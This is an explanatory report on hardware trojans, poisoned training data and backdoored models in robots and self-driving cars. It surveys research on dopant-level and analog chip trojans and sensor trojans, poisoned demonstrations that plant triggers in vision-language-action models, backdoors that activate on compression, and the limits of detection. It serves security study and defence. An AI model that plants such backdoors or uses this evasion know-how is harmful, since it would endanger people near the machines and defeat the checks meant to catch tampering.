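# Hardware trojans, poisoned training data and opaque primary computers in robots and autonomous vehicles

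## What is a robot or self-driving car built from, and who could tamper with it?

Physical AI means AI systems that perceive the physical world and act in it through a machine, such as a robot, drone or vehicle. The term is new, and VerWey (2026) notes in *Physical AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that some companies prefer "embodied AI" and that people often use the two terms interchangeably. The leading international robotics association does not count self-driving cars or drones as robots, but the distinction hardly matters for tampering. A humanoid robot and an automated car both carry sensors, motors and a computer that turns sensor readings into movement, and their makers buy many of those parts, and often some of the software, from other companies.

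The owner of a robot or self-driving car can inspect very little of it. Hidden behaviour can come from the hardware, the training data or the primary computer. A hardware trojan is a deliberate malicious change to a chip, sensor or circuit board that stays inactive until a set condition occurs. Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. The primary computer is the onboard computer that runs main functions such as balance, movement or driving. It is opaque if the owner cannot inspect or change its software, firmware (the low-level software stored in a device) or network traffic, and the owner then has no good way to rule out hidden behaviour.

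Humanoid robots now ship in the tens of thousands, though counts differ. VerWey's primer, from February 2026, still put shipments in the hundreds. The market-research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than five times the figure for a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). For the same six months, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists counts of 19,100, more than 22,000, and more than 30,000, the last from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese vendors.

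### The parts

VerWey divides a robot's hardware into structure, actuators, power, sensors and computing. A humanoid's structure is a frame of light alloy or carbon fibre with roughly 20 to 30 degrees of freedom, meaning independent ways its joints can move. The actuators, usually 20 to 30 or more, are the motors and gearboxes at those joints. A battery of 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours supplies the power. The sensors include two to four depth cameras, force sensors at the main joints, touch sensors in the hands, microphones, and inertial units that track tilt and acceleration so the robot can keep its balance.

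A robot or self-driving car has a primary computer and many microcontrollers. The primary computer consists of one or more powerful onboard computers that run the AI models, using a graphics processor or a similar chip. The microcontrollers are small chips that each handle some piece of low-level control. For example, when the primary computer sends a command to raise a robot's left arm, a microcontroller near the shoulder turns that command into current through a motor. An attacker who controls the primary computer can therefore order any movement that the microcontrollers will accept, while one who controls a microcontroller can ignore those orders. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in such systems, that a compromised low-level controller could override higher-level commands and defeat the safety limits that the planning software imposes.

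Feng and colleagues describe robots and automated vehicles using the same four layers. In a car, the bottom layer contains the cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), satellite positioning, inertial sensors, steering, brakes and propulsion. The second layer contains the operating system, the device drivers and the middleware, which passes messages between programs. The third contains the algorithms that locate the car, recognise what is around it, predict what other road users will do and plan a path. The top layer is mostly outside the car and consists of maps and models on remote servers, data from the whole fleet, remote diagnostics and over-the-air updates.

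Some robots now merge several software steps into one. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, so *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places it in both the planning module and the policy module, which chooses each action. Merging the steps is convenient for engineers, but it removes a point at which someone could have compared the plan with the movement.

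Robots have no standard bill of materials (the list of parts in a product). VerWey writes that each company assembles its own, often from off-the-shelf parts such as CATL batteries, Sony cameras and NXP microcontrollers. Nearly all of these suppliers also serve bigger industries, such as cars and aerospace, and will put those customers first when parts run short. A robot maker ordering a few thousand chips is in a weak position to insist on inspecting their internals.

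Some markets, however, have one dominant supplier. Harmonic Drive Systems of Japan holds 80% of the market for the precision gears it makes. Gears have no circuits in which to hide anything, so this shows dependence more than exposure to tampering. Computing is more worrying. *Embodied AI*, by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes a Chinese robotics sector that relies on Nvidia's AI chips and software even as it rapidly moves the rest of its hardware supply to domestic firms. A shared computing platform lets one bad component spread further than it could if parts lists varied.

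### One chip, from design to repair

The microcontroller in that shoulder joint begins as a set of design files. The design house writes some of them and licenses others from outside firms as ready-made blocks of circuitry, because licensing a tested block is cheaper than designing a new one. The vendor of a block, the designer of the rest of the chip, or the integrator who joins the pieces could hide extra logic in the design.

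An attacker could also tamper with the design software, which translates an engineer's description of the chip into a network of logic gates and then into a physical layout. A tampered tool could change the circuit during translation, or make the later comparison between description and circuit miss the change. In *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026) mapped such possibilities at each stage and counted 717 attacks, 60 of which they rated highly feasible. These are combinations in a classification scheme, and the team built and ran three attacks.

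Most chip design companies no longer own a modern factory, so they send the finished layout to an outside foundry as a file. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) lists who could alter the chip at this point: a dishonest or compromised foundry, a single rogue process engineer, or someone who intercepts the file.

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, scores the severity of collusion between people in these positions. A designer, an integrator and a manufacturer working together score 10. Without the manufacturer the score falls to 8, and without the designer it falls to 6. The paper's explanation is that a trojan has to stay inactive during testing, so it should respond only to a very rare combination of inputs, and the designer knows best which combinations are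 rare. A manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout, where an inspector is more likely to notice it.

Rekhi and colleagues note that their scale gives only a rank order. The manufacturer's low rank also depends on the assumption that a foundry must add something to the chip. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* describes foundries replacing or altering existing logic cells in ways that are hard to detect afterwards. If that works well, a foundry is in a stronger position to tamper with a chip than the NIST ranking suggests.

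Packaging seals the fabricated silicon in its case, after which nobody can add a circuit to the chip itself. Rekhi and colleagues therefore leave the later stages, except testing, out of their analysis of trojans inside chips. Testers cannot insert a trojan, but a corrupt or careless test house can let one through.

After the silicon is fixed, the firmware and the board around it can still be changed. A board assembler could fit a counterfeit part or add a component that is not in the plans. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, judge that firmware changes are most likely to enter during programming, refurbishment and repair. Technicians have legitimate reasons to reprogram chips at those stages, which makes a malicious change harder to notice. A repair shop that cannot alter a transistor can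 still install software that changes how the motor moves. Component suppliers, board makers and integrators each control part of this process, and none of them sees all of it.

### One model, from recordings to an update

The model that controls a robot's or car's movements has its own supply chain. For a robot, it usually starts with demonstrations, in which a person steers the machine through a task while software records the camera images and movements. For a car, it starts with driving logs. Smith and Ingram (2025), drawing on their work at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, observe in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that most organisations use public or commercial datasets because collecting and labelling enough data is expensive. Anyone who contributes recordings can include bad ones. A labelling contractor, or whoever maintains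 the scripts that clean the data before training, can change what the model learns from an example.

Developers usually download a public base model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own recordings. The base model is a file of weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Its original trainer could have planted hidden behavior in the weights, and so could anyone able to replace the file in the repository. During fine-tuning, the developer's staff could do the same, as could any outsider whose recordings are used for training.

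Engineers then compress the model to fit on the robot, typically by rounding its weights from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones. Smith and Ingram cite several research teams who showed that an attacker can prepare a model so that compressing it triggers the bad behaviour. Developers who test only the full-size version can miss this, because the robot runs the compressed one.

Finally, whoever controls the over-the-air update channel can replace the model, the firmware or both on every machine that accepts the update. Feng and colleagues trace an attack in which a poisoned recording enters the training set, training leaves a hidden behaviour in the weights of a vision-language-action model (VLA), and a particular scene activates that behaviour much later, when the robot is in someone's building. By then the person who supplied the recording may be hard to find.

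The chip and the model are open to different attackers. To alter a chip before packaging, an attacker needs inside access to one of a few specialised firms or to the tools they use, and the change is permanent. To alter a model, an attacker may need only an account on a site that hosts datasets. If someone detects the tampering, though, the manufacturer can replace the model by the same route that delivered it.

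### Trojans, backdoors and plain mistakes

News reports tend to call any hidden weakness in a machine a "backdoor". The word covers at least two quite different things, and people often use it for two more.

| | Planted on purpose? | Where it sits | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware trojan | Yes | A chip, sensor or circuit board | A set condition, such as a rare combination of signals |
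| Model backdoor | Yes | The weights of a trained model | Something in the model's input, such as an object in view |
| Remote-access backdoor | Sometimes; it may be a leftover from development | The device's software or network services | An outsider who connects |
| Vulnerability | No | Anywhere in hardware or software | An attacker who finds and uses it |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart. If a researcher finds an undocumented login on a robot, an engineer may have left it there for maintenance and forgotten it, or someone may have wanted a way in. The login works identically in both cases, so finding it proves that access is possible but doesn't show why the login was put there. Hashmat and colleagues make a similar distinction in chip-design software, between accidental weaknesses and deliberate interference with trusted tools.

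"Trojan" causes confusion too, since programmers have long used it for malicious software that poses as something useful. Gong and colleagues classify problems by where they start, putting a poisoned VLA under the model and a trojanized package for ROS 2, a widely used robot middleware, under the software supply chain. Neither is a hardware trojan. The difference matters because a software update can remove a bad package but not a circuit etched in silicon.

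### Trigger, payload and success rate

Hardware trojans and model backdoors both have a trigger, which is the condition, signal or object that activates them, and a payload, which is what they do once active. The standard illustration, which Smith and Ingram reproduce, is a 2017 experiment in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg poisoned the training data of a model that recognises road signs. Afterwards the model classified a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. The square is the trigger and the wrong label is the payload. A model like this handles ordinary stop signs normally, so it would pass a test that used only ordinary signs.

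The attack success rate is the share of triggered trials in which the attacker achieves their aim, so it depends on what that aim was. A model might label 180 of 200 test images of stop signs with yellow squares as speed limits, 10 as some other sign and 10 correctly. The rate is then 90% if the attacker wanted a speed limit label and 95% if any wrong label would do.

With robots, the gap between causing a failure and controlling the outcome can be far wider. An arm can fail to pick up a cup in many ways, and an attacker who can only make it fail has much less power than one who can choose where it goes. An attack's measured success rate also depends on how often the robot fails with no trigger present. If a robot normally drops three cups in ten, an attack that has no effect would still appear to succeed 30% of the time.

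### Why a moving machine is different

When malware corrupts a spreadsheet, someone can often catch the error before acting on it, or restore yesterday's copy. There is less time to catch an error in a moving machine, because its actions change its surroundings and therefore what its sensors detect, and the error can grow as the machine moves before anything corrects it. Restoring a backup also can't undo an injury the machine has caused. Feng and colleagues note that the same perception model can be harmless on its own and hazardous once connected to actuators. They also treat physical actions as typically irreversible.

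Switching off a misbehaving robot, as one would an office computer, can itself do damage. A walking humanoid that loses power may fall on someone nearby. Feng and colleagues give the examples of a joint lock that releases while the robot holds a heavy load and a brake that engages during fast motion. An attack's payload could simply trigger one of these normally useful actions at the wrong moment.

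Tampering with a machine in a repair shop affects only that machine, but a fleet shares its models and updates, so a single bad update can reach every vehicle or robot that installs it, including those already in motion. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, warns that an attacker might be "one software update or hack away" from directing many robots at once. Most of the paper's scenarios are speculative and involve a future AI with general human-level ability, but the warning about updates does not depend on them.

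## How does a hardware trojan work?

The trigger is the hardest part of a hardware trojan to design. The payload can be as simple as one extra logic gate that forces a wire to zero, but the trigger has to stay off through factory tests and years of ordinary use, then work reliably when the attacker wants it to.

A trojan can easily be designed to wait for a rare condition. If it activates only when 64 wires carry one particular pattern of ones and zeros, a tester trying a billion patterns a second would need almost 600 years to go through them all. But a circuit that monitors 64 wires takes up space, and an inspector who compares the chip with its design may notice it. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a trade-off in which making a trigger harder to find by testing makes it easier to find by inspection. The best-known trojan designs are attempts to avoid this trade-off.

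### Place, trigger and payload

Researchers classify hardware trojans by where the attacker inserts them, what activates them and what they do. An attacker has more freedom in the design files than anywhere else in the supply chain, but changes made there must pass every later check. A malicious foundry cannot enlarge the chip or move anything on it, but its changes go through few checks afterwards.

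*An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) divides triggers into combinational and sequential. A combinational trigger activates when several signals take set values at the same moment. In a robot's shoulder controller, for example, it could activate when one exact position command coincides with one exact temperature reading. A sequential trigger activates after a series of events, which it usually tracks with a counter, so the same controller might fail after its ten-millionth movement. Two other kinds of trigger are analog. One builds up electric charge, and the other responds to an outside physical signal, such as a laser or ultrasound.

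Some trojans have no trigger and are always on. *Automatic Hardware Trojan Insertion using Machine Learning* (2022) points out that, to stay hidden, such a trojan must not disturb the chip's normal function.

*Unleashing GHOST* (2024) classifies payloads by whether they change what a circuit does, leak information from it or disable it. A trojan can leak a secret without a network connection by encoding it in small variations in timing or power consumption, which someone nearby can read with measuring equipment.

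### Changing a chip without adding anything to it

A foundry makes transistors by adding impurities called dopants to small regions of silicon. Some dopants make a region conduct through positive charges and others through negative ones. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014, extended from a 2013 conference paper) describes how a foundry could make a gate give the same output whatever its input by swapping the two types in a few places. The swap makes some connections inside the gate permanent and stops others from working. It adds no transistors or wires, and photographs of the wiring match the design.

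A stuck gate resembles an ordinary manufacturing fault, which routine tests should catch, so the team chose gates whose failure would not show. Their first target was a circuit derived from the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. It encrypts one stored value with another to produce 128-bit numbers for uses such as encryption keys. In the version the team tested, the trojan fixed 224 of the 256 stored bits by altering four of the 32 transistors in each affected storage cell. An attacker who knew the fixed bits would have about 4.3 billion possible outputs to try, which a computer can do quickly. The encryption step scrambled the remaining random bits so thoroughly that the output still passed the US standards agency's statistical tests. The generator also tests itself each time it powers up by comparing a short checksum with a stored value, but an attacker can choose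 the fixed bits so that the two match.

Becker and colleagues' second trojan leaks an encryption key. They altered gates in an encryption circuit so that its results stayed correct but its power consumption depended on the secret data. In noise-free simulated measurements, the correct key stood out with a correlation above 0.99.

Becker and colleagues worked with chip layouts and simulations and did not manufacture a chip. They also overestimated how well their trojans would escape inspection. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues examined a real chip that used the same principle and could tell the dopant types apart with an electron microscope. This can take up to 16 times as many images as photographing a metal layer, so finding these trojans is possible but laborious.

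This kind of trojan endangers a robot mostly indirectly. If the robot's computer used such a generator to make the keys for its network connections, an attacker who guessed the keys could read its traffic and perhaps send it commands.

### A trigger that works like a leaking bucket

Dopant trojans are small because they have no trigger. Yang and colleagues built a circuit, A2, whose trigger is as selective as a counter, though the circuit is not much bigger than a single gate. A2 taps one wire in a processor. Each time the wire switches, a little charge moves into a capacitor, a component that stores charge, and between switches the charge leaks away. Occasional switching never fills the capacitor, but rapid switching adds charge faster than it can leak. Once the voltage passes a threshold, the circuit changes one stored bit elsewhere on the chip.

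The chosen bit records whether the running program has ordinary rights or full control of the processor. An attacker flips it by running a program that keeps repeating an operation normal software almost never repeats. The capacitor needs only about 7 to 14 switches in quick succession. A digital counter that the team designed for comparison needed 91 standard circuit cells and nearly a hundred times the area to do the same job.

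Yang and colleagues then had the processor manufactured and tested the attack on real chips, which gives much stronger evidence than a simulation. The attack worked in all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. Five ordinary benchmark programs did not trigger it at any of those temperatures. The trojan took up less than 0.08% of the chip, and its power consumption was far smaller than the normal fluctuations in the processor's. Hou, He and colleagues have since worked on detecting analog trojans from within the chip, in *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (2018).

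Five programs is not many, though. The team also knew which wire was which, because they had produced the chip layout themselves. A real foundry receives only shapes, so it would first have to reconstruct the circuit and work out which wire to tap and which bit to change. Yang and colleagues argue that standard checking software makes this feasible. There were also plenty of wires to choose from, since about 3% of the processor's wires rarely switched in one benchmark.

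For a robot, a bigger limitation is that the attacker has to run a program on the chip. Anyone who can do that on a primary computer has already got past much of its security, although A2 would turn limited access into full control. Yang and colleagues also mention, but did not test, a radar chip whose trojan activates when the radar detects a certain type of plane. That attacker would not need to run any software, because the trigger would arrive through the sensor.

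### SenTrojan: a trojan in the sensor itself

In a typical sensor, a transducer turns light, pressure or sound into a weak electrical signal, an amplifier strengthens it, a filter removes noise and a converter turns the result into numbers. Everything before the numbers is the analog front end. *SenTrojan* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) targets this part because many kinds of sensor share the same basic circuitry and because a physical signal from outside can reach it, so the attacker needs no password or network connection. The robot's software receives only the final numbers and has nothing to check them against unless a second sensor measures the same thing.

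Researchers have fooled sensors with lasers and ultrasound for years, but those attacks rely on accidental weaknesses that other sensor models may not have. SenTrojan deliberately builds a weakness into the sensor. Wang and colleagues give two designs.

The logic-driven design adds a small monitoring circuit beside the signal path. The circuit draws so little current that the sensor's readings stay accurate. It checks whether the incoming signal has a chosen strength or frequency. If the trigger comes through the sensor's own input, the circuit also checks that it has lasted a few seconds, longer than a factory test. A latch then keeps the trojan on while a switch replaces the sensor's output. Some sensors cannot pick up a suitable trigger, so the team added a transducer to them. This let the team activate a trojan in a temperature sensor with light and one in a brake-pressure sensor with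 ultrasound. These circuits needed 11 to 15 small parts.

The effect-driven design adds one part or none. All amplifiers distort signals that are too strong or too fast, and engineers normally choose components that keep the distortion out of the readings. The attacker chooses slightly worse ones, so ultrasound or radio waves that a normal sensor would filter out leave a false reading, much as an AM radio recovers a voice from a wave that vibrates too fast to hear. In a test on one temperature sensor, lengthening the wires was enough to make radio interference shift the readings 4.9 times as far as before. An investigator who found such a change might well blame a manufacturing defect or cost-cutting. This design gives the attacker less control, since it mainly produces false readings and works on fewer kinds of sensor.

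Wang and colleagues describe three payloads:

- **Static spoofing** makes the sensor report one constant false value, which can last until someone resets it.
- **Dynamic spoofing** makes the readings follow a signal that the attacker controls, so they can look plausible.
- **Permanent denial of service** stops the sensor from giving valid readings. In one test the trojan short-circuited a light sensor and heated it above 170°C, and the sensor did not recover when the team switched it off and on again.

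### How well SenTrojan worked

The team tested 14 altered sensors of six kinds: light, temperature, sound, infrared, pressure and tilt. These covered 13 models, because one microphone model was tested once with each design. The team triggered the trojan in each sensor 50 times and counted a success only when it produced the intended effect. The success rate ranged from 82% to 100% and averaged above 95%. The lowest rate came from a light sensor whose packaging weakened the laser beam.

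When no trigger was present, the altered sensors' readings were more than 97% similar to those of normal sensors. Drift, noise and response time differed by less than 5% on average. Power consumption differed more, by up to 16.5% in one of the tilt sensors, but a sensor's power consumption also varies a good deal in normal use.

None of the logic-driven trojans activated by accident, but the tests were short. The team watched the light sensors for 72 hours, played ten hours of recorded audio to the microphones and left an infrared sensor at an office doorway for four hours. By the statistical rule of three, seeing no accidental activations in 72 hours cannot exclude a rate as high as one a day. An attacker who wants a trojan to stay hidden in a fleet of cars for years needs a far lower rate.

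Distance is another limit. The laser trials took place at 1 metre and the main microphone trials at 20 centimetres. The longest range the team reports is 5.1 metres, for silencing a microphone with ultrasound; without the trojan, the same equipment reached half a metre. Hitting a small sensor on a moving car with a laser would be much harder, and Wang and colleagues rate lasers as the most difficult trigger to use.

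They also tried the trojans in larger systems. In the braking test, a real pressure sensor fed a simulated car. Once the trojan was triggered, the sensor gave the reading for an unpressed pedal, and the car hit an obstacle that it had stopped short of in the normal run. The simulated controller depended on that one reading, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen in a car with a second brake sensor. In the flight test, the team added a 30-degree error to the readings from a tilt sensor and fed them to a simulated aircraft, which rolled to the right and lost height. The trojan could produce errors of up to 159 degrees in that sensor and 26 degrees in another model.

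Two demonstrations used real equipment. In one, the trojan recovered a spoken command from ultrasound, and the team fed it into the microphone of a car's voice assistant, which opened the car's door. In the other, they made a commercial intruder alarm fail to detect a person and also report an intruder when the area was empty.

None of the 14 sensors was a camera, lidar or radar, the sensors a self-driving car relies on most. The tilt results are the most worrying for walking robots, because a humanoid that received a tilt reading 26 degrees off would lean to correct it and probably fall. Wang and colleagues did not test this on a robot. Most of their trojans were prototypes on separate circuit boards, which anyone who opened the case would notice, but they built one into a microphone module, where it took up about 6 by 2 millimetres.

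Wang and colleagues suggest shielding as the first defence, with metal against radio waves, opaque covers against lasers and foam against sound. Shielding can only block signals that the sensor doesn't need, so foam is little help for a microphone, which needs to pick up sound. They also propose comparing sensors with one another while the machine runs, and testing new sensors with unusual frequencies and strengths. Such tests would miss a trigger that has to last a long time. Comparing electrical measurements with a trusted reference may reveal the logic-driven circuits, but the effect-driven changes leave very little to measure.

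### Motors, flight controllers and car electronics

Few published experiments have tested hardware trojans in the parts that move a machine. *A Survey on Security and Privacy Issues of UAVs* (2021) suggests that a trojan in a drone's flight controller could slow the propellers or leak encryption keys, but cites no test of either. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) still lists trojans in drone processors and sensors as a subject that needs study. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) uses a keylogging virus in a ground station as its example of a drone trojan, but that virus is software.

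The literature doesn't cover trojans in cars much better. *Two-Point Voltage Fingerprinting* (2021) cites a paper on a hardware trojan that blocks the CAN bus, the network that links a car's electronic units. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), a guide to threat analysis for vehicle engineers, calls trojans a relevant threat but leaves them out of its scope.

*Glitch in the Sky* (Hsiao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed drone study covered here, describes an implant that nobody has built yet. An attacker would intercept a flight controller during shipping, hide a tiny circuit board inside and reseal the case. At a chosen moment, the implant would briefly disturb the processor's power supply, making the processor skip or garble an instruction. The target is the failsafe in PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. The failsafe is the code that brings a drone home or lands it when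 the radio link fails or the battery runs low.

The team used laboratory equipment, in place of the implant, to disturb a development board running part of the failsafe code. Successful disturbances most often caused the failsafe to take no action. In a software simulation of the emergency-battery case, about 5% of injected faults (1,363 of 26,976) had an effect that an attacker could exploit.

Hsiao and colleagues then tested the effect of a disabled failsafe in a flight simulator by manually setting its decision to "none". When the radio link was lost or the battery was critically low, the drone hovered instead of flying home. When the battery reached the emergency level, the drone still landed, apparently because the autopilot gives landing a higher priority. The team warns of crashes and hijacking, but the effects in the simulated flights were milder.

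For motors, the closest experiment is a small student project. In *Hardware Trojans in Power Conversion Circuits*, Sillman and Suresh (2023) simulated a power converter, which regulates voltage by switching current on and off very quickly. A trojan made of two logic gates locked one switch on, which raised the output from 1 volt to 1.2 volts. Motor drives use the same kind of switching, so a similar trojan could plausibly stop or overload a motor, but they did not simulate one.

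### What each design demands of the attacker

| Design | Who could insert it | What the attacker needs later | What researchers built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopant trojan | A foundry | The fixed bits, or a way to measure power consumption | Layouts and simulations |
| A2 | A foundry, or the firm that lays out the chip | A program running on the chip | Ten working chips |
| SenTrojan, logic-driven | A sensor designer, foundry, board assembler or repairer | A light or ultrasound source near the sensor | Sensors with added circuits |
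| SenTrojan, effect-driven | A sensor designer, foundry, board assembler or repairer | An ultrasound, sound or radio source near the sensor | Sensors with one added part or none |
| Drone power implant | Anyone who handles the controller in transit | Nothing, since it would activate itself | A bench test without the implant |

Foundry access is the rarest kind of access in the table, and it is poorly suited to targeting a particular victim. Every chip made from an altered set of masks carries the trojan, so the attacker cannot easily choose which robots receive it, and a laboratory that takes apart a single chip can expose the whole operation. An assembler or repairer can choose individual machines, but has to modify each one separately and fit the changes into the space inside its case.

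Trojans are getting easier to design. *CITADEL* (2026) describes building them by hand as slow work that must be redone for each chip, and uses language models to insert them automatically, in order to supply realistic examples for testing detection methods. An attacker could save labour in the same way, but would still need access to the chip's design.

Altering firmware is easier still. A software trojan can be a single line of code or configuration (*A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans*, 2023). Someone who can open a drone's case to fit an implant can often reprogram the controller instead. Unlike someone who puts a trojan in a chip, this attacker can also wait until the machine has an owner worth attacking, fix the code if it fails and delete it afterwards.

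Attackers have more reason to target hardware when the software is well protected. In slides presenting A2, Yang and colleagues argue that success in software security forces attackers down to lower layers. That makes sense for a machine that refuses firmware its maker has not signed, because a trojan in the chip can sit beneath that check and will survive a complete reinstallation of the software. It makes much less sense for a robot that accepts any firmware, since an attacker who compromised its chip at a foundry would be wasting money.

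Effect-driven sensor trojans may be an exception. They can be made without a foundry and contain no code for an investigator to find, and the altered part looks like a poor component choice. An attacker who works on a sensor assembly line might prefer one to a firmware attack, even where the firmware is unprotected.

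## Can a tampered chip or sensor be detected?

A good laboratory can find many hardware trojans if it has the chip's design files and can destroy the chip. A robot's owner usually doesn't have the design files and needs the chip to keep working, so they can't use the most reliable methods.

Engineers look for trojans mainly by checking the design before manufacture, testing whether the finished chip gives the right outputs, measuring its power consumption, timing or emissions, or taking it apart and photographing the silicon. Most of these methods need a trojan-free reference to compare the chip with.

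### Functional testing

In functional testing, an engineer feeds inputs to a chip and checks the outputs against its specification. Factories do this to find manufacturing faults, and it will often catch a trojan that is always on and changes the results. A chip whose trojan needs a trigger will pass unless the tester happens to produce that trigger.

If the trigger is a specific pattern of k bits, a random input matches it with probability 1 in 2^k, so a tester needs about 2^k inputs on average to find it. At a million inputs a second, a 32-bit trigger takes about 72 minutes to find, a 48-bit trigger about nine years and a 64-bit trigger about 585,000 years. A tester who tries 2^k random inputs still has a 37% chance of missing the pattern. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou, 2026) notes that trojan triggers are often as rare as one state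 in 2^64.

A tester who has the design can shorten the search for a trojan's trigger by concentrating on wires that rarely switch. But a trigger may also depend on a long sequence of events, and a test that resets the chip every few seconds will never complete a sequence that takes longer than that. The tester must also notice the payload, and checking the chip's outputs will not reveal a trojan that leaks a key only through power consumption.

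### Power, timing and emissions

A dormant trojan still draws a little current and slightly slows the signal on any wire it taps. Side-channel measurement can in principle detect these effects in a chip's power consumption, timing or electromagnetic emissions without activating the trojan.

The effects can be tiny, though. Untampered chips from the same factory differ slightly in power and speed. According to *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026), this variation can mask a trojan, as can noise from the surroundings. For example, if good chips vary by 5% in power consumption, one with a trojan that adds 0.1% will look normal. The A2 trojan and the effect-driven sensor changes of Wang and colleagues are hard to find for this reason.

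### The reference-chip problem

A tester needs a baseline to recognize an abnormal measurement. The baseline usually comes from a "golden" chip, one known to be clean, but a robot maker has no obvious place to get one. Comparing chips made from the same altered masks won't reveal the trojan, because they all have it. Comparison works better when a repairer or assembler has altered only a few units, since those may stand out from the rest.

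A laboratory can partly get around this by measuring a few chips, taking them apart to confirm that they are clean and keeping the measurements as a reference. It can also simulate a clean chip's emissions from the design files, though Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) point out in *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection* that the simulation requires an accurate model and a design the tester can trust.

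In *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026), Tahghigh and Salmani tried to detect trojans without a reference. They added trojans to an encryption circuit on an FPGA, a type of chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. They then recorded the circuit's electromagnetic emissions for 1,000 inputs and used software to sort the recordings into groups. A second group, clearly separate from the main one, would suggest a trojan. When one of the trojans activated at around the 500th input and stayed on, the recordings split into two distinct groups.

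This method only detects trojans that activate often during the measurements, so it would miss one that activates only on a robot's ten-millionth movement. The software treats groups smaller than about 2–5% of the recordings as noise, and the final decision rule clears any chip whose estimated share of abnormal behaviour is below 20%.

Tahghigh and Salmani's other method is for trojans that are always on. They analysed the emissions over time windows of different lengths. In a clean circuit, the pattern changes with window length because different stages of the computation dominate. A trojan that never stops keeps the pattern more constant. This revealed both trojans they tried, although the signature of one faded in longer windows. The method is sensitive to noise and probe placement. The evidence comes from a single encryption circuit doing one repetitive job, which is much easier to analyse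 than a robot's processor running many programs at once.

### Checking the design before manufacture

A design is a file, so checking it involves no noise or manufacturing variation. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, lists several kinds of check. Code coverage analysis finds parts of the design that no test has exercised, where a trigger is likely to be. Equivalence checking proves that two descriptions of a circuit behave identically, such as the engineer's description and the network of gates that the design software made from it. Other formal methods prove that a specified event can never happen, such as a secret key reaching an output pin.

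These proofs are strong, but each covers only the property it checks. Equivalence checking will catch logic that a tampered tool added during translation, but it will miss a trojan that came in with a licensed block, because that trojan is in both of the descriptions being compared. A proof about the secret key won't rule out a trojan that stops a motor. Checking the design also can't show whether the foundry altered it during manufacturing.

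Many researchers now use machine learning to examine the netlist, the list of a chip's gates and the connections between them. The software labels each gate as ordinary or suspicious. *An Enhanced Adaptive Graph Neural Network (AGNN) for Hardware Trojan Identification* (2026) reports that its detector correctly labeled more than 99% of trojan gates and more than 99% of ordinary ones, averaged over standard test circuits.

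Trojan gates are so rare that even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. One circuit in the test had 5,426 ordinary gates and 15 trojan gates. A detector that cleared 99% of the ordinary gates would raise about 54 false alarms on that circuit, so even if it caught all 15 trojan gates, almost four in five of its alarms would be false.

Whitten and colleagues report less favorable figures. Their test set had 11,392 gates, of which 72 belonged to trojans. Their main detector found 50 of the 72 and wrongly flagged 54 ordinary gates. They compared it with an older method, for which published results showed that roughly 95% of flagged gates were false alarms. An engineer can check 54 false alarms, but at the same rate a design with a million gates would produce about 4,700.

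Even these scores may be too high. Trust-Hub, the benchmark collection that most researchers use, contains several versions of the same circuit with different trojans in them. If an experimenter divides the gates at random, the test includes near-copies of what the detector saw in training. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, measured how much this matters, using 16 circuits from five families:

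| Detector | How they divided the data | Trojan gates found | Ordinary gates wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Gates at random | 94% | 0.11% |
| XGBoost | Whole family kept out of training | 55% | 0.74% |
| Random forest | Gates at random | 85% | 0.06% |
| Random forest | Whole family kept out of training | 39% | 0.31% |

A robot maker's chip will not be a variant of a benchmark circuit, so the relevant rows are those with a whole family kept out of training. In the hardest family, the detectors found only 11–20% of the trojan gates.

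Five families is a small sample, and Xiao and colleagues do not claim that industrial designs would show the same drop. A better detector may also avoid most of the drop. Whitten and colleagues cite a system, SALTY, that found 98.5% of trojan gates in families it had not trained on. It also correctly cleared 98.1% of ordinary gates, but Trust-Hub has 158 ordinary gates for each trojan gate, so that rate would produce about three false alarms for every trojan gate found.

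### Photographing the finished chip

Design checks cannot catch a dishonest foundry, so someone has to inspect the finished chips. Puschner, Moos and colleagues did this for four chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). They milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, took several thousand pictures of the lowest layer with an electron microscope and lined these up with the design. Software then compared each standard cell, a small ready-made block of logic, with the cell at the same position in the design.

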